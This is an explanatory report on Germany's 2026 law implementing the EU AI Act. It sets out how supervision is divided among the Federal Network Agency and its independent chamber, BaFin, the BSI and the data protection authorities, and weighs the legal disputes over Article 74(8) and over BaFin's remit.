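# Germany's other AI Act supervisors: BaFin, BSI and the data protection authorities

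## What the AI Act requires of national supervisors, and the German bodies involved

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, but national authorities chosen by each state do most of the enforcement. Germany chose its authorities in an act abbreviated KI-MIG, which took effect on 29 July 2026. The default supervisor is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), a regulator of telecoms, energy, post and railways. The KI-MIG makes exceptions for finance, for police and courts, and for anything the German states' own public bodies do with AI. Germany's data protection authorities had wanted part of the supervisory work.

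### Two kinds of authority, and a missed deadline

A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the AI Act, much as product inspectors check toys and electrical goods. It can order corrections or impose fines. The model comes from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on product checks, which the AI Act extends to every AI system it covers. Inspectors can demand documents, enter business premises, open investigations on their own initiative and take a system off the market.

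The AI Act gives supervisors powers that ordinary product inspections don't require. The European Commission's *Article 74*, in the version as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to give the authority full access to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. The authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and has already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

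A notifying authority supervises testing bodies, not AI systems. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside testing body before they go on sale. A body that wants to issue these certificates applies to the notifying authority, which checks its competence and independence, authorises it, and reports it to the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects, the body can start certifying. Among systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems can currently need such a certificate. The KI-MIG makes the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) the notifying authority for these systems for the time being.

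The European Commission's *Article 70* requires every member state to have at least one authority of each kind and to choose one market surveillance authority as the "single point of contact" for the Commission, other member states and the public. The authorities' staff need an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety, among other things. That is a lot to expect of one existing authority, but the article allows a country to divide the tasks among several.

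Member states had to name their authorities, publish contact details and report on resources by 2 August 2025. Article 70 expressly sets that date for the last two duties. The deadline for naming the authorities follows from the date on which the whole chapter began to apply, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* also gives as 2 August 2025. Germany was 361 days late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of the national preparations, found most member states behind schedule a week before the deadline. The Federal Network Agency was already preparing. Its web page *Single point of contact* described the tasks of the future contact point, with the proviso that the new federal government or the legislature might decide otherwise.

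### Who must supervise what

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. The authority that supervises the product normally supervises the AI as well. Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, five of which matter for the German dispute. The examples below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

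| Annex III point | Area | Example | Who must supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database | Article 74(8) applies if the use serves law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy |
| 5 | Essential services | Scoring a loan applicant's creditworthiness | Article 74(6) applies if a regulated financial institution does it as part of its financial services |
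| 6 | Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation | Article 74(8) |
| 7 | Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine visa applications | Article 74(8) |
| 8 | Justice and democracy | Helping a judge research the law and apply it to a case | Article 74(8) |

The rest of the annex covers critical infrastructure (point 2), education (point 3) and employment (point 4). A system that marks exams or filters job applications is also high-risk, but the AI Act lets each member state decide who supervises such systems.

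Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor by default oversees high-risk AI systems that financial institutions under EU financial services law sell or use, as long as the system is directly connected with the financial service. This covers a bank's credit-scoring model, but probably not the software the bank uses to sort job applications. Article 74(7) lets a member state name a different authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination. Germany kept the default and chose BaFin, its financial supervisor. It could have given the Federal Network Agency this work as well, but it would have needed to justify the exception.

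**Article 74(8)** is the provision that caused the trouble. For police, border, court and election AI, and for biometrics in those settings, a member state must choose between two options. It can name the data protection authorities, or it can name another authority "designated pursuant to the same conditions" as those in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for policing and criminal justice. Those four articles describe how a data protection supervisor has to be built:

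- It acts with complete independence, free from outside influence, and neither seeks nor takes instructions.
- It has its own staff and a separate public budget.
- Its members need relevant qualifications and experience, in particular in data protection, and gain office through a transparent procedure.
- They serve for at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job.

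The main question is how much of this an "other authority" has to match. On a narrow reading, it only needs freedom from instructions, but a wide reading also covers the budget, qualifications and appointment procedure, which makes it quite hard to find or build a qualifying body that doesn't closely resemble a data protection authority. The German data protection authorities read the paragraph as referring to them. Simmons & Simmons also note that the English wording arguably presupposes an existing authority, which would rule out one created for the purpose. Other language versions are more open, and no court has settled the point.

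The same paragraph bars market surveillance from affecting the independence of the courts or interfering with them when they act in their judicial capacity. A supervisor may therefore examine a legal research tool that a court uses, but not the judgment that a judge writes with it.

Supervisors outside the scope of Article 74(8) face a looser standard. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Simmons & Simmons report that legal scholars disagree about whether this means the complete independence of a data protection authority or something less. If it means complete independence, a supervisor that takes instructions from a minister would struggle to meet the requirement, whatever kind of AI it supervises.

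Article 77 gives a role to authorities that protect fundamental rights but do not supervise AI as such. These include equality bodies and also data protection authorities, since data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. They can obtain documents produced under the AI Act when they need them for their own work. If the documents do not show whether someone has violated fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 77*). A data protection authority that loses the argument over Article 74(8) can therefore still use these powers, but since July 2026 it has had to do so through whichever authority won.

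### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That last change and the new timetable for high-risk AI come from the "Digital Omnibus on AI", an amending law that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect three days later, two days before the KI-MIG.

The duties for high-risk AI were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in products. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the main reasons were delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Germany's own delay therefore contributed slightly to the postponement.

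A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that already runs such software and leaves it unchanged therefore has until then to comply.

In December 2026, the German supervisors have the AI Act's prohibitions and transparency rules to enforce, but no duties for high-risk AI systems. Most of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. A ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The transparency rules include a duty to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text.

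The Omnibus did not change Article 74, so the rules on financial supervisors and on police AI are the same as in 2024. It changed only a paragraph on guidance for companies in Article 70, but it changed Articles 75 and 77 considerably.

Article 75 now gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a language model developer's own chatbot, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions for AI in products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, systems that police or border authorities themselves provide, and those of financial institutions that fall under Article 74(6).

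On the wording of the article, these exceptions do not cover a model developer that sells its own system to a police force, because the developer is not a law enforcement authority. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and the national authority would supervise the police as user. Election AI is not among the exceptions either, although Article 74(8) covers it. A German authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it, through the Federal Network Agency as single point of contact. The Office must answer within four months.

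Under the old Article 77, a fundamental rights body could request documents on Annex III systems directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now has to ask that authority, which must hand over the material without undue delay, obtaining it from the provider or user where necessary. The right now covers information as well as documents, and is no longer limited to Annex III systems. The recitals add that these bodies keep any power to question companies directly under other laws, so a data protection authority can still investigate under data protection law.

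### The five German bodies

The KI-MIG is the first article of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It draws on authorities with quite different histories. The table also includes the Data Protection Conference (DSK), which is a forum of authorities and has no supervisory powers of its own.

| Body | Work before the AI Act | Independence from ministers | Head or chair in December 2026 |
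|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | Regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways | Belongs to the Economics Ministry's portfolio; independent in some fields, such as energy regulation | Its president, with vice-presidents |
| BaFin | Supervises banks, insurers and securities firms | Works under the legal and technical oversight of the Finance Ministry | Its president, with a board of executive directors |
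| BSI | Protects federal networks, certifies IT products, warns of security flaws | Belongs to the Interior Ministry's portfolio | Its president |
| Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) | Supervises data protection in federal bodies and in telecoms and postal companies | Fully independent; takes no instructions | The Federal Commissioner, whom the Bundestag elects for five years |
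| DSK | Agrees common positions of the federal and state data protection authorities | Its members are all independent | The data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg; the chair rotates yearly |

Only the data protection authorities already met the conditions of Article 74(8) when the AI Act was being adopted, because EU lawmakers wrote those conditions for them. BaFin and the BSI were never serious candidates to supervise police AI. The Federal Network Agency was a candidate, but it did not qualify because it was an ordinary agency under a minister. The KI-MIG therefore sets up a separate chamber inside the agency, which takes no instructions and consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents.

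The data protection authorities had the required independence but no joint body that could speak for them with legal force. Germany has a federal commissioner and separate state authorities. They try to agree on common positions in the DSK, which works through resolutions, guidance and statements, according to a press release of the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026). In June 2026 the state authorities unanimously adopted the *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (2026), a paper that calls for a statutory basis for the DSK and for majority decisions that bind its members. By then the Bundestag had voted on the KI-MIG.

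## The data protection authorities' claim and the ministry drafts, 2024 to 2025

The German data protection authorities claimed the supervisory work before the AI Act was in force. On 3 May 2024, less than two months after the European Parliament adopted the law, they offered in a position paper, the DSK's *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2024), to take on market surveillance of AI in general, well beyond the police, border and court systems that Article 74(8) covers.

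### The claim of May 2024

The DSK proposed that the BfDI supervise systems that companies offer throughout Germany. AI that companies and public bodies use or develop internally would go to whichever authority already supervises their data protection, usually a state authority. The BfDI would also represent Germany on the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate. Specialised supervisors would keep fields such as cars, finance and critical infrastructure.

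The DSK's main reason was that data protection supervision would continue in any case. The AI Act does not replace the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and most AI systems process personal data, so a company would have to deal with two authorities if another body supervised its AI. The DSK said in a press release five days later, *Datenschutzkonferenz bezieht Position* (2024), that only the data protection authorities could offer advice and supervision from a single source. The position paper also cited the authorities' independence, their experience with complaints, and Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which in the DSK's view already made them responsible for police and court AI.

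The DSK also argued, less convincingly, that additional market surveillance authorities would make it hard to apply the AI Act uniformly. Its own proposal would have involved 18 such authorities, the BfDI and 17 state authorities, two of them in Bavaria. The proposal relied on these authorities' existing coordination, which is not binding.

The EDSA's *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden* (2024) made more limited recommendations. The EDSA, in English the European Data Protection Board, brings together the data protection authorities of the member states. On 16 July 2024 it recommended these authorities as supervisors for the Article 74(8) systems. For the rest of Annex III it asked governments only to consider them, except in fields, such as finance, where the AI Act prescribes a supervisor. It added that the new tasks would require more staff and money.

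### The ministries choose the Federal Network Agency

Two successive federal governments decided otherwise. The previous government's economy and justice ministries (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz and Bundesministerium der Justiz) wrote the first draft, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, which is undated but apparently from January 2025. The next government's digital ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung (2025), revised it under the same title. The revision is dated 11 September 2025, and the ministry presented it a day later, according to the law firm Heuking's *New draft bill for the implementation of the AI Regulation* (2025).

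| Task | DSK, May 2024 | Economy and justice ministries, early 2025 | Digital ministry, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance in general | BfDI and state data protection authorities | Federal Network Agency | Federal Network Agency |
| Police, border, court and election AI | BfDI and state data protection authorities | Chamber inside the Federal Network Agency | Chamber inside the Federal Network Agency |
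| AI in regulated finance | Financial supervisors | Financial supervisors | Mainly BaFin, including for firms that only German law regulates |
| Notifying authority for biometric AI | No proposal | Federal Network Agency | The future Cyber Resilience Act authority, with the BSI standing in until Germany names one |
| AI that state public bodies use | State data protection authorities | Federal Network Agency or its chamber | Federal Network Agency or its chamber |

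Both drafts left AI in products to the existing product authorities. The digital ministry defined BaFin's share by listing 25 types of company, from banks and insurers to crypto service providers. It added an annual report by the chamber to the Bundestag and a review of the whole structure within three years.

The economy and justice ministries had calculated that the Network Agency would need 129 additional posts by 2027 and about €17 million a year, plus IT costs. The digital ministry left the figures out until the ministries had agreed on them. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, a response for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Sombetzki (2025) regretted their omission because outsiders could not assess the funding.

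The two drafts give almost word for word the same reasons for passing over the data protection authorities:

- If several authorities share the work, it becomes unclear who is responsible, and companies and public bodies have to deal with different contacts.
- Different authorities might interpret the AI Act differently. The ministries thought this likely because data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation.
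- AI specialists are scarce, and several authorities would compete for them and build up the same expertise separately.

The ministries' solution would have avoided split responsibilities for companies but not for the police. A company that sells face recognition to police forces and private security firms would have dealt only with the Network Agency, whereas the DSK's proposal for police AI would have given it two supervisors. The police would have had two supervisors under the ministries' solution, because their data protection authority already supervises the same system under the Law Enforcement Directive and the chamber would have been added. The DSK objected to this double supervision in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* of 10 October 2025. The drafts also spread the remaining work over BaFin and numerous product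 authorities, so the ministries did not regard split responsibilities as a problem everywhere.

The point about product regulation is harder to dismiss. In 2024 the DSK described the AI Act as essentially product regulation, but the experience it listed was in advice, complaints and cooperation. The Network Agency has market surveillance staff, whom the chamber was to use, but it lacks experience with policing and the courts. The digital ministry wrote that no supervisory structures existed yet in these areas. That is true of product checks, but it overlooks the data protection authorities, which already supervise the police.

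In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, a response from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute, Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) considered the ministry's reasoning too narrow. They argued that protecting fundamental rights and promoting innovation are equal aims of the AI Act, so which matters more has to be judged provision by provision. Because Article 74(8) singles out a few uses that are especially sensitive for fundamental rights, they argued that knowledge of product regulation shouldn't decide who supervises those uses, and they preferred the BfDI.

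Other responses were divided over the role of the data protection authorities. The BDI, the federation of German industry, preferred the chamber to them. Sombetzki welcomed the Network Agency as a central contact for the public but wanted the data protection authorities involved where AI is used in policing, border control and the courts. The state of Hessen complained that the draft did not name the fundamental rights bodies that Article 77 provides for, although data protection and anti-discrimination authorities had important expertise.

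### The claim narrows

By the summer of 2025, the data protection authorities were asking for a smaller role. On 31 July, two days before the deadline for naming supervisors, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, urged the federal government to name them. His press release, *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (HmbBfDI, 2025), said the AI Act envisages data protection authorities as supervisors "at least for some areas".

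The state authorities said so more explicitly on 4 September in a press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025), protesting against an earlier version of the digital ministry's 11 September draft. They wrote that neither the Network Agency nor the data protection authorities needed to have all market surveillance powers, and they insisted only on the systems in Article 74(8). Meike Kamp, Berlin's commissioner, accused the ministry of massively weakening fundamental rights for these systems. She found it odd that the ministry wanted to exclude the authorities from so sensitive an area precisely because they focus on those rights.

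The DSK adopted the same position in October. It no longer asked to become the general supervisor, but demanded that the federal and state data protection authorities supervise the Article 74(8) systems. It also wanted the law to guarantee that these authorities' decisions on data protection questions would be final and bind the Network Agency, and to confirm that they could run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's guidance.

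The authorities were now claiming a smaller role, but on stricter legal grounds. In 2024 they had mostly argued that they were the sensible choice. Kamp now maintained that EU law had already assigned them the task and that the German legislature had no say. The opinion is less consistent, because its first sentence criticises the ministry for not using the "possibility" of giving the task to the data protection authorities, which implies that there was an alternative.

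### Does Article 74(8) require an existing authority?

Besides the data protection authorities, Article 74(8) allows an "other authority", which on the DSK's reading must already supervise under the Law Enforcement Directive. This second option lets a member state that has given such supervision to a separate, fully independent body use that body for AI as well. Germany has given it to the data protection authorities, so both options lead to the same result there.

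The DSK based this on recital 159, part of the AI Act's introductory explanations. The recital concerns the authorities that supervise biometric AI in policing, border control and the courts. It says that any limits the AI Act places on their access to sensitive operational data should not affect their powers under the Law Enforcement Directive. The DSK argued that an authority can only keep powers it already has, so the legislators must have had the existing supervisors in mind. It added that the legislators could agree on exceptions to the ban on police face recognition only because adequate supervision was assured.

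The most serious of several problems with this reading is that it makes the second option redundant. In the European Commission's English text, the first option already covers the competent data protection authorities under the GDPR "or Directive (EU) 2016/680". A separate body that supervises data protection under the Directive would fall under those words, so a member state would not need the second option to name it.

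The recital is also less clear than the DSK suggests. Its last sentence protects the powers of "national data protection authorities" as if these could be different from the market surveillance authorities mentioned just before it. The sentence about existing powers makes sense even if only some countries choose their data protection authorities for this role. A recital can help interpret an article, but it cannot remove an option that the article grants. The bargain over police face recognition, as the DSK describes it, called for adequate supervision, which need not come from an existing authority.

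All language versions of the AI Act have equal legal force. The German *benannte*, like the English "designated", can refer to an earlier decision. But the German text refers to the same conditions "as those" in Articles 41 to 44, which compares one designation with another. That wording fits a new authority at least as well as an existing one. In 2024 the EDSA paraphrased the option as other authorities "with the same independence requirements", without requiring that they already exist. This counts against the DSK's reading, since the EDSA had good reason to favour data protection authorities.

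The digital ministry based its own argument on the English text. It argued that "authority" is a broad term, so an independent unit within a larger agency can qualify as long as nobody can instruct or supervise it. Braun and colleagues doubted that EU lawmakers had such a unit in mind. On balance, the text allows Germany to name a body that has never supervised data protection, but this does not settle whether the chamber meets the conditions for such a body.

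### May a federal agency supervise the state police?

The DSK also made a separate constitutional argument. Under Articles 30 and 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the states carry out public tasks and administer even federal laws unless the constitution provides otherwise. Article 87(3) makes an exception by allowing the federation to set up a federal agency, or by extension give an existing one more work, in fields where the federation has the power to legislate. Both ministries relied on the federal power over economic law, because the AI Act mainly regulates products. The DSK replied that a school authority or police force using AI for its own purposes is not taking part in a market, so it is subject to school law or police law, which are matters for the states.

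Suppose a state police force buys a face recognition system and connects it to the cameras on a town square to find an abducted child. The DSK's objection does not rule out federal supervision of the manufacturer, which has put a product on the market. But the police only use the system. The AI Act bans live face recognition by the police in public places, with a few exceptions. One covers the search for abducted people, but only if national law allows it, in this case the state's police act. To check whether the police comply, the federal agency would have to interpret that act, and if it found a breach, it could order the state's police to stop. According to the DSK, the Basic Law reserves this kind of review for state authorities. The same applies if the police develop the system themselves, because they don't sell it to anyone.

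The ministry's draft would have reduced the conflict. It barred the chamber from reviewing whether individual deployments met the AI Act's main conditions for biometric searches, because courts can already review those decisions. The chamber could not have decided whether the police were entitled to search for this child. But it could have checked whether officers followed the manufacturer's instructions and whether trained staff oversaw the system, so a federal body would still have supervised a state one.

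The DSK's argument is weaker if the police run the same software over footage of a robbery. The DSK treats law enforcement as exclusively a state matter, but criminal procedure is largely federal law. The federation can therefore legislate there and has at least an arguable case for using a federal agency. The DSK's case is considerably stronger for schools and for averting danger, as in the search for the child.

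Braun and colleagues shared the constitutional doubts. They cited a 2003 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, under which federal and state administrations are in principle separate and self-contained. They also noted that the draft exempted public bodies from fines, an exemption that would have been unnecessary if the draft had not covered them. The problem went well beyond the police, since states also run universities, hire their own staff and issue residence permits. But the same doubts apply to the BfDI, which they preferred, because it is also a federal authority. The DSK avoided this problem by dividing the work between the BfDI and the state authorities.

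A study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a private foundation, recommended the Network Agency as supervisor but concluded that full centralisation would require a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the federation and the states. In its draft, the digital ministry said it had considered a treaty for a single central authority and rejected it, mainly because there was no time to conclude one before the EU deadline. The ministry kept this explanation from the earlier draft, although the deadline had passed by September 2025.

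If the constitutional argument is right, the Network Agency cannot supervise state police and schools, but that does not make the data protection authorities their supervisors. Each state could choose its own supervisor, within the limits of Article 74(8). By February 2026 the government's bill provided for the states to make this choice. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, criticised this and warned of fragmented supervision.

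## Parliament divides the tasks, February to July 2026

The federal cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026 and sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament in which the state governments sit. Because the cabinet had marked the bill as particularly urgent, it could go to the Bundestag on 9 March, before the Bundesrat had given its opinion. The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, and four days later the Bundesrat adopted a critical opinion. The Bundestag passed an amended bill on 11 June, and the Bundesrat let it pass on 10 July. The opening formula in the Bundesgesetzblatt of 28 July is the one used for laws that do not need the Bundesrat's consent, so the Bundestag could have overruled an objection.

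The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, changed little about who supervises what. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the far-right AfD and the Greens voted against the bill in committee, and the Left abstained. The AfD objected to the cost of €49 million a year for all authorities and to the 43 new posts at the Network Agency. The Greens thought the supervisors would be too weak and short of resources. The 43 posts are a third of the 129 that the previous government's ministries had calculated.

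The digital ministry had already planned a review after three years. The governing parties added an evaluation within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and the SPD presented the earlier date as an improvement. The duties for high-risk AI under Annex III only begin on 2 December 2027, so the first evaluation will cover less than two months of supervising such systems.

### BaFin's share

Section 2(3) of the KI-MIG makes BaFin the market surveillance authority for AI systems that are "directly connected" with a regulated financial activity. This applies only if one of the 25 types of firm that BaFin supervises sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.

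The system does not have to be high-risk, so the KI-MIG goes further than Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which puts only high-risk systems under financial supervisors. BaFin therefore also enforces the prohibitions and the transparency rules. For example, if a bank's chatbot takes loan applications, BaFin can check whether customers are told that they are dealing with a machine.

BaFin's remit includes the large German banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung explained in the bill's official reasons that the AI Act gives the ECB no market surveillance tasks. BaFin passes on any findings the ECB needs for its own supervision.

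Section 2(4) covers financial institutions that BaFin does not supervise. Their existing financial supervisor also supervises their AI. For a small regional insurer, for example, this is the responsible state authority. The Bundestag made an exception for insurance, investment and loan brokers who work under an ordinary trade licence. The Network Agency supervises their AI. Under the original bill, the task might have fallen to the chambers of commerce and trade offices that license them. A bank and an independent loan broker that use the same software can therefore have different supervisors for it.

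The Network Agency may investigate AI that federal tax and customs authorities use to administer taxes, but it needs the agreement of the Finance Ministry, which also oversees BaFin, before it can enforce anything. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. The digital ministry justified this by citing the federal revenue administration's special position in the Basic Law. It added that the Finance Ministry must act independently and impartially, which would be difficult for a ministry judging an authority under its own direction.

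### BaFin's powers and who pays

BaFin has the same investigative powers as the other market surveillance authorities. It can examine systems remotely, for example through a programming interface, and bring in outside specialists for technical work. It may enter business premises during normal working hours, and at other times only to prevent an urgent danger.

Under section 11(7), an administrative objection or lawsuit does not suspend BaFin's orders or the penalty payments it imposes to enforce them. If BaFin tells a bank to stop using a credit-scoring model, the bank has to stop while it sues, unless a court grants interim relief. The KI-MIG has a similar rule for some radio equipment and medical devices, but none for the Network Agency. Under general administrative law, a challenge normally suspends the Network Agency's orders unless the agency specifically orders immediate enforcement.

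The supervised firms pay for BaFin's work. Article 4 of the implementing act adds the new costs to the levy that finances BaFin, with separate accounts for banking and insurance. A firm that BaFin inspects must reimburse the cost of the inspection, including any outside specialists. The government estimated BaFin's additional work at €2.1 million a year, plus about €160,000 to set up structures and train staff. At the 1,600 hours per post that the bill uses elsewhere, the additional work amounts to just under 20 full-time posts.

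### What does "directly connected" mean?

The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "directly". The consequences are easiest to see in a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, sort job applications and manage its own risks.

The credit-scoring model clearly falls under BaFin's supervision. The official reasons list creditworthiness checks as a typical case, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Both are high-risk uses under point 5 of Annex III. Once the high-risk duties apply, a rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the model's role in the decision, and BaFin can fine the bank up to €50,000 if it refuses. It is less clear which authority would be responsible for a software company that sold the model to the bank. The bank's use brings the system within BaFin's remit, but the software company is not a firm that BaFin supervises.

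The Network Agency supervises the hiring tool, because choosing employees is not a financial service. The bank therefore has two AI supervisors, and only one of them can issue orders that automatically remain in force during a lawsuit.

The disputed case is the risk-management model, for example one that estimates how many of the bank's loans will default in a recession. No customer deals with such a model, but a bank needs these estimates to lend responsibly, and BaFin already checks how banks make them.

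The Bundesrat argued in its opinion, published with the government's reply (Bundesregierung, 2026), that the connection is obvious for credit scoring but unclear for controlling, risk management and personnel. It cited recital 158 of the AI Act, which it said names the rules on risk management and corporate governance as a reason for choosing the financial supervisor. It also pointed out that the KI-MIG requires only a "connection", not a direct one, when it assigns AI in products to the product authorities. In a separate request, the Bundesrat warned that banks and supervisors would constantly have to ask what a particular system was for, and suggested that BaFin might supervise all AI in banks.

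The government refused on three grounds:

- Specialised authorities already exist for many of the areas in which banks use AI, and the use of AI alone is no reason to move responsibility to BaFin.
- BaFin would have to build up expertise far from its core task, for example in personnel matters.
- Article 74(6) of the AI Act itself requires a direct connection with the financial service.

It expected nearly all cases to be clear and the rest to be resolved quickly in practice.

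The argument from Article 74(6) is weak. The article sets a financial supervisor's default remit, but it does not stop a member state from expanding it. The government did so when it extended BaFin's remit to systems that are not high-risk and to firms regulated only under German law. The argument about expertise is stronger, at least for hiring. The Network Agency supervises hiring tools in every other industry, and a bank's tool can discriminate against applicants in the same ways as a retailer's.

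But the government answered only the easy part of the objection, giving credit scoring and personnel as examples. It did not say who supervises risk management, although the states had raised the question and a recital supported them. The wording of the KI-MIG can be read either way. BaFin seems the more sensible choice because it already examines the same models under banking law.

This question matters less in practice than the exchange suggests. A model that only estimates losses across a loan portfolio is not normally high-risk, and the transparency rules hardly affect software that no customer sees. The question would become important if the bank used the model's results to make decisions about individual borrowers, but the model would then be part of credit scoring, for which BaFin is responsible anyway.

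### The AI Market Surveillance Chamber

The KI-MIG keeps the chamber that both earlier drafts had proposed for police, border, court and election AI. Its three members are the president of the Network Agency, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. In March 2026 the president was Klaus Müller, who spoke for the agency at the committee hearing. The chamber decides by simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie, which can only arise if a member is absent or abstains. The chamber has a secretariat and can use the agency's staff and equipment.

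The chamber's remit covers the high-risk systems in Article 74(8), except those that public bodies of the states use or sell, which the states supervise. It therefore supervises federal bodies, such as the Federal Police and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, and the companies that sell such systems. It handles the whole procedure, including the decision to open an investigation.

The chamber may also have to certify systems. When police, immigration or asylum authorities want to put a biometric system into service and the AI Act requires an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a private testing body. The official reasons assign this work to the Network Agency, which in this area presumably means the chamber, so the chamber would supervise systems it had approved itself.

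Unlike BaFin, the chamber is responsible only for high-risk systems. The committee report counts the prohibitions among the tasks of all the market surveillance authorities in section 2. Some police uses are banned, such as predicting solely from a personality profile that a person will commit a crime. But a system that does this is arguably not a high-risk system, in which case the Network Agency, which lacks the chamber's independence, would supervise it as the default authority. Article 74(8) does not prevent this because it also refers only to high-risk systems. Until December 2027, the prohibitions are more important for the police than the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

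Several rules limit what the chamber can do:

- As in the ministry's draft, it cannot review individual biometric searches. It may check that the police documented a search, but not whether the search was lawful.
- It cannot normally collect data from public bodies if this would expose a confidential source or classified information. It may do so in an individual case if its task requires it, with special precautions.
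- Before it acts against a public body, it must give the authority that oversees that body a chance to comment. It can skip this step in urgent cases, but not if the body is a law enforcement authority.
- Neither the chamber nor any other authority can fine a public body for breaching the AI Act.

The AI Act lets member states choose whether to adopt the last rule. If the Federal Police use a face recognition system with untrained staff, the chamber can order them to correct this or stop using the system, but it cannot fine them. The manufacturer still risks a fine for breaching its own duties. German law also generally rules out penalty payments against public authorities, so the chamber depends on the police to follow its orders.

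The chamber reports to the Bundestag by 31 March each year. The digital ministry described this as democratic control over a body that no minister can instruct. The first report, on 2026, will cover five months in which the chamber had no high-risk duties to enforce.

### Is the chamber independent enough?

The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber meets the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, because its members come from the Network Agency. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities to comply with EU law and avoid infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to court. The Bundesrat also repeated the data protection authorities' view that Article 74(8) leaves no room for a different kind of supervisor.

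The government replied in three sentences that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the solution did not violate EU law, and that the chamber acted with complete independence and met the conditions. The official reasons give a somewhat fuller defence.

| Condition in the directive | What Germany provides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Complete independence, no instructions | Section 4(3) of the KI-MIG repeats these requirements almost word for word | The members also run an agency that is subject to ministerial oversight in other fields |
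| Own staff and a separate public budget | Agency staff answer only to the members while they work for the chamber | The KI-MIG provides no separate budget, and the cost estimate combines the chamber with the agency's other market surveillance |
| Qualified members, in particular in data protection, and a transparent appointment | The Federal President appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents | The KI-MIG does not require any experience in data protection |
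| A term of at least four years and protection from dismissal | The law on the agency's organisation regulates terms and reappointment | The KI-MIG adds no protection of its own |

The Left gave the first weak point as its main reason for abstaining. A ban on instructions protects the members when they decide a case about the Federal Police, but they still lead an agency whose other AI work the digital ministry oversees and whose posts and funding come through ministry budgets. The government can reply that the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide regulatory disputes and served as the model, also sit inside a larger authority. But those chambers do not have to meet the conditions of the Law Enforcement Directive.

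The government had considered making the whole agency independent, or creating a completely independent department within it. It chose the chamber after weighing "legal requirements" against "practical feasibility", according to the official reasons. This reasoning is odd, since a member state must meet the conditions in Article 74(8) even when doing so is inconvenient. The committee rejected a Green motion for an independent office modelled on the one inside the Network Agency that coordinates the supervision of online platforms.

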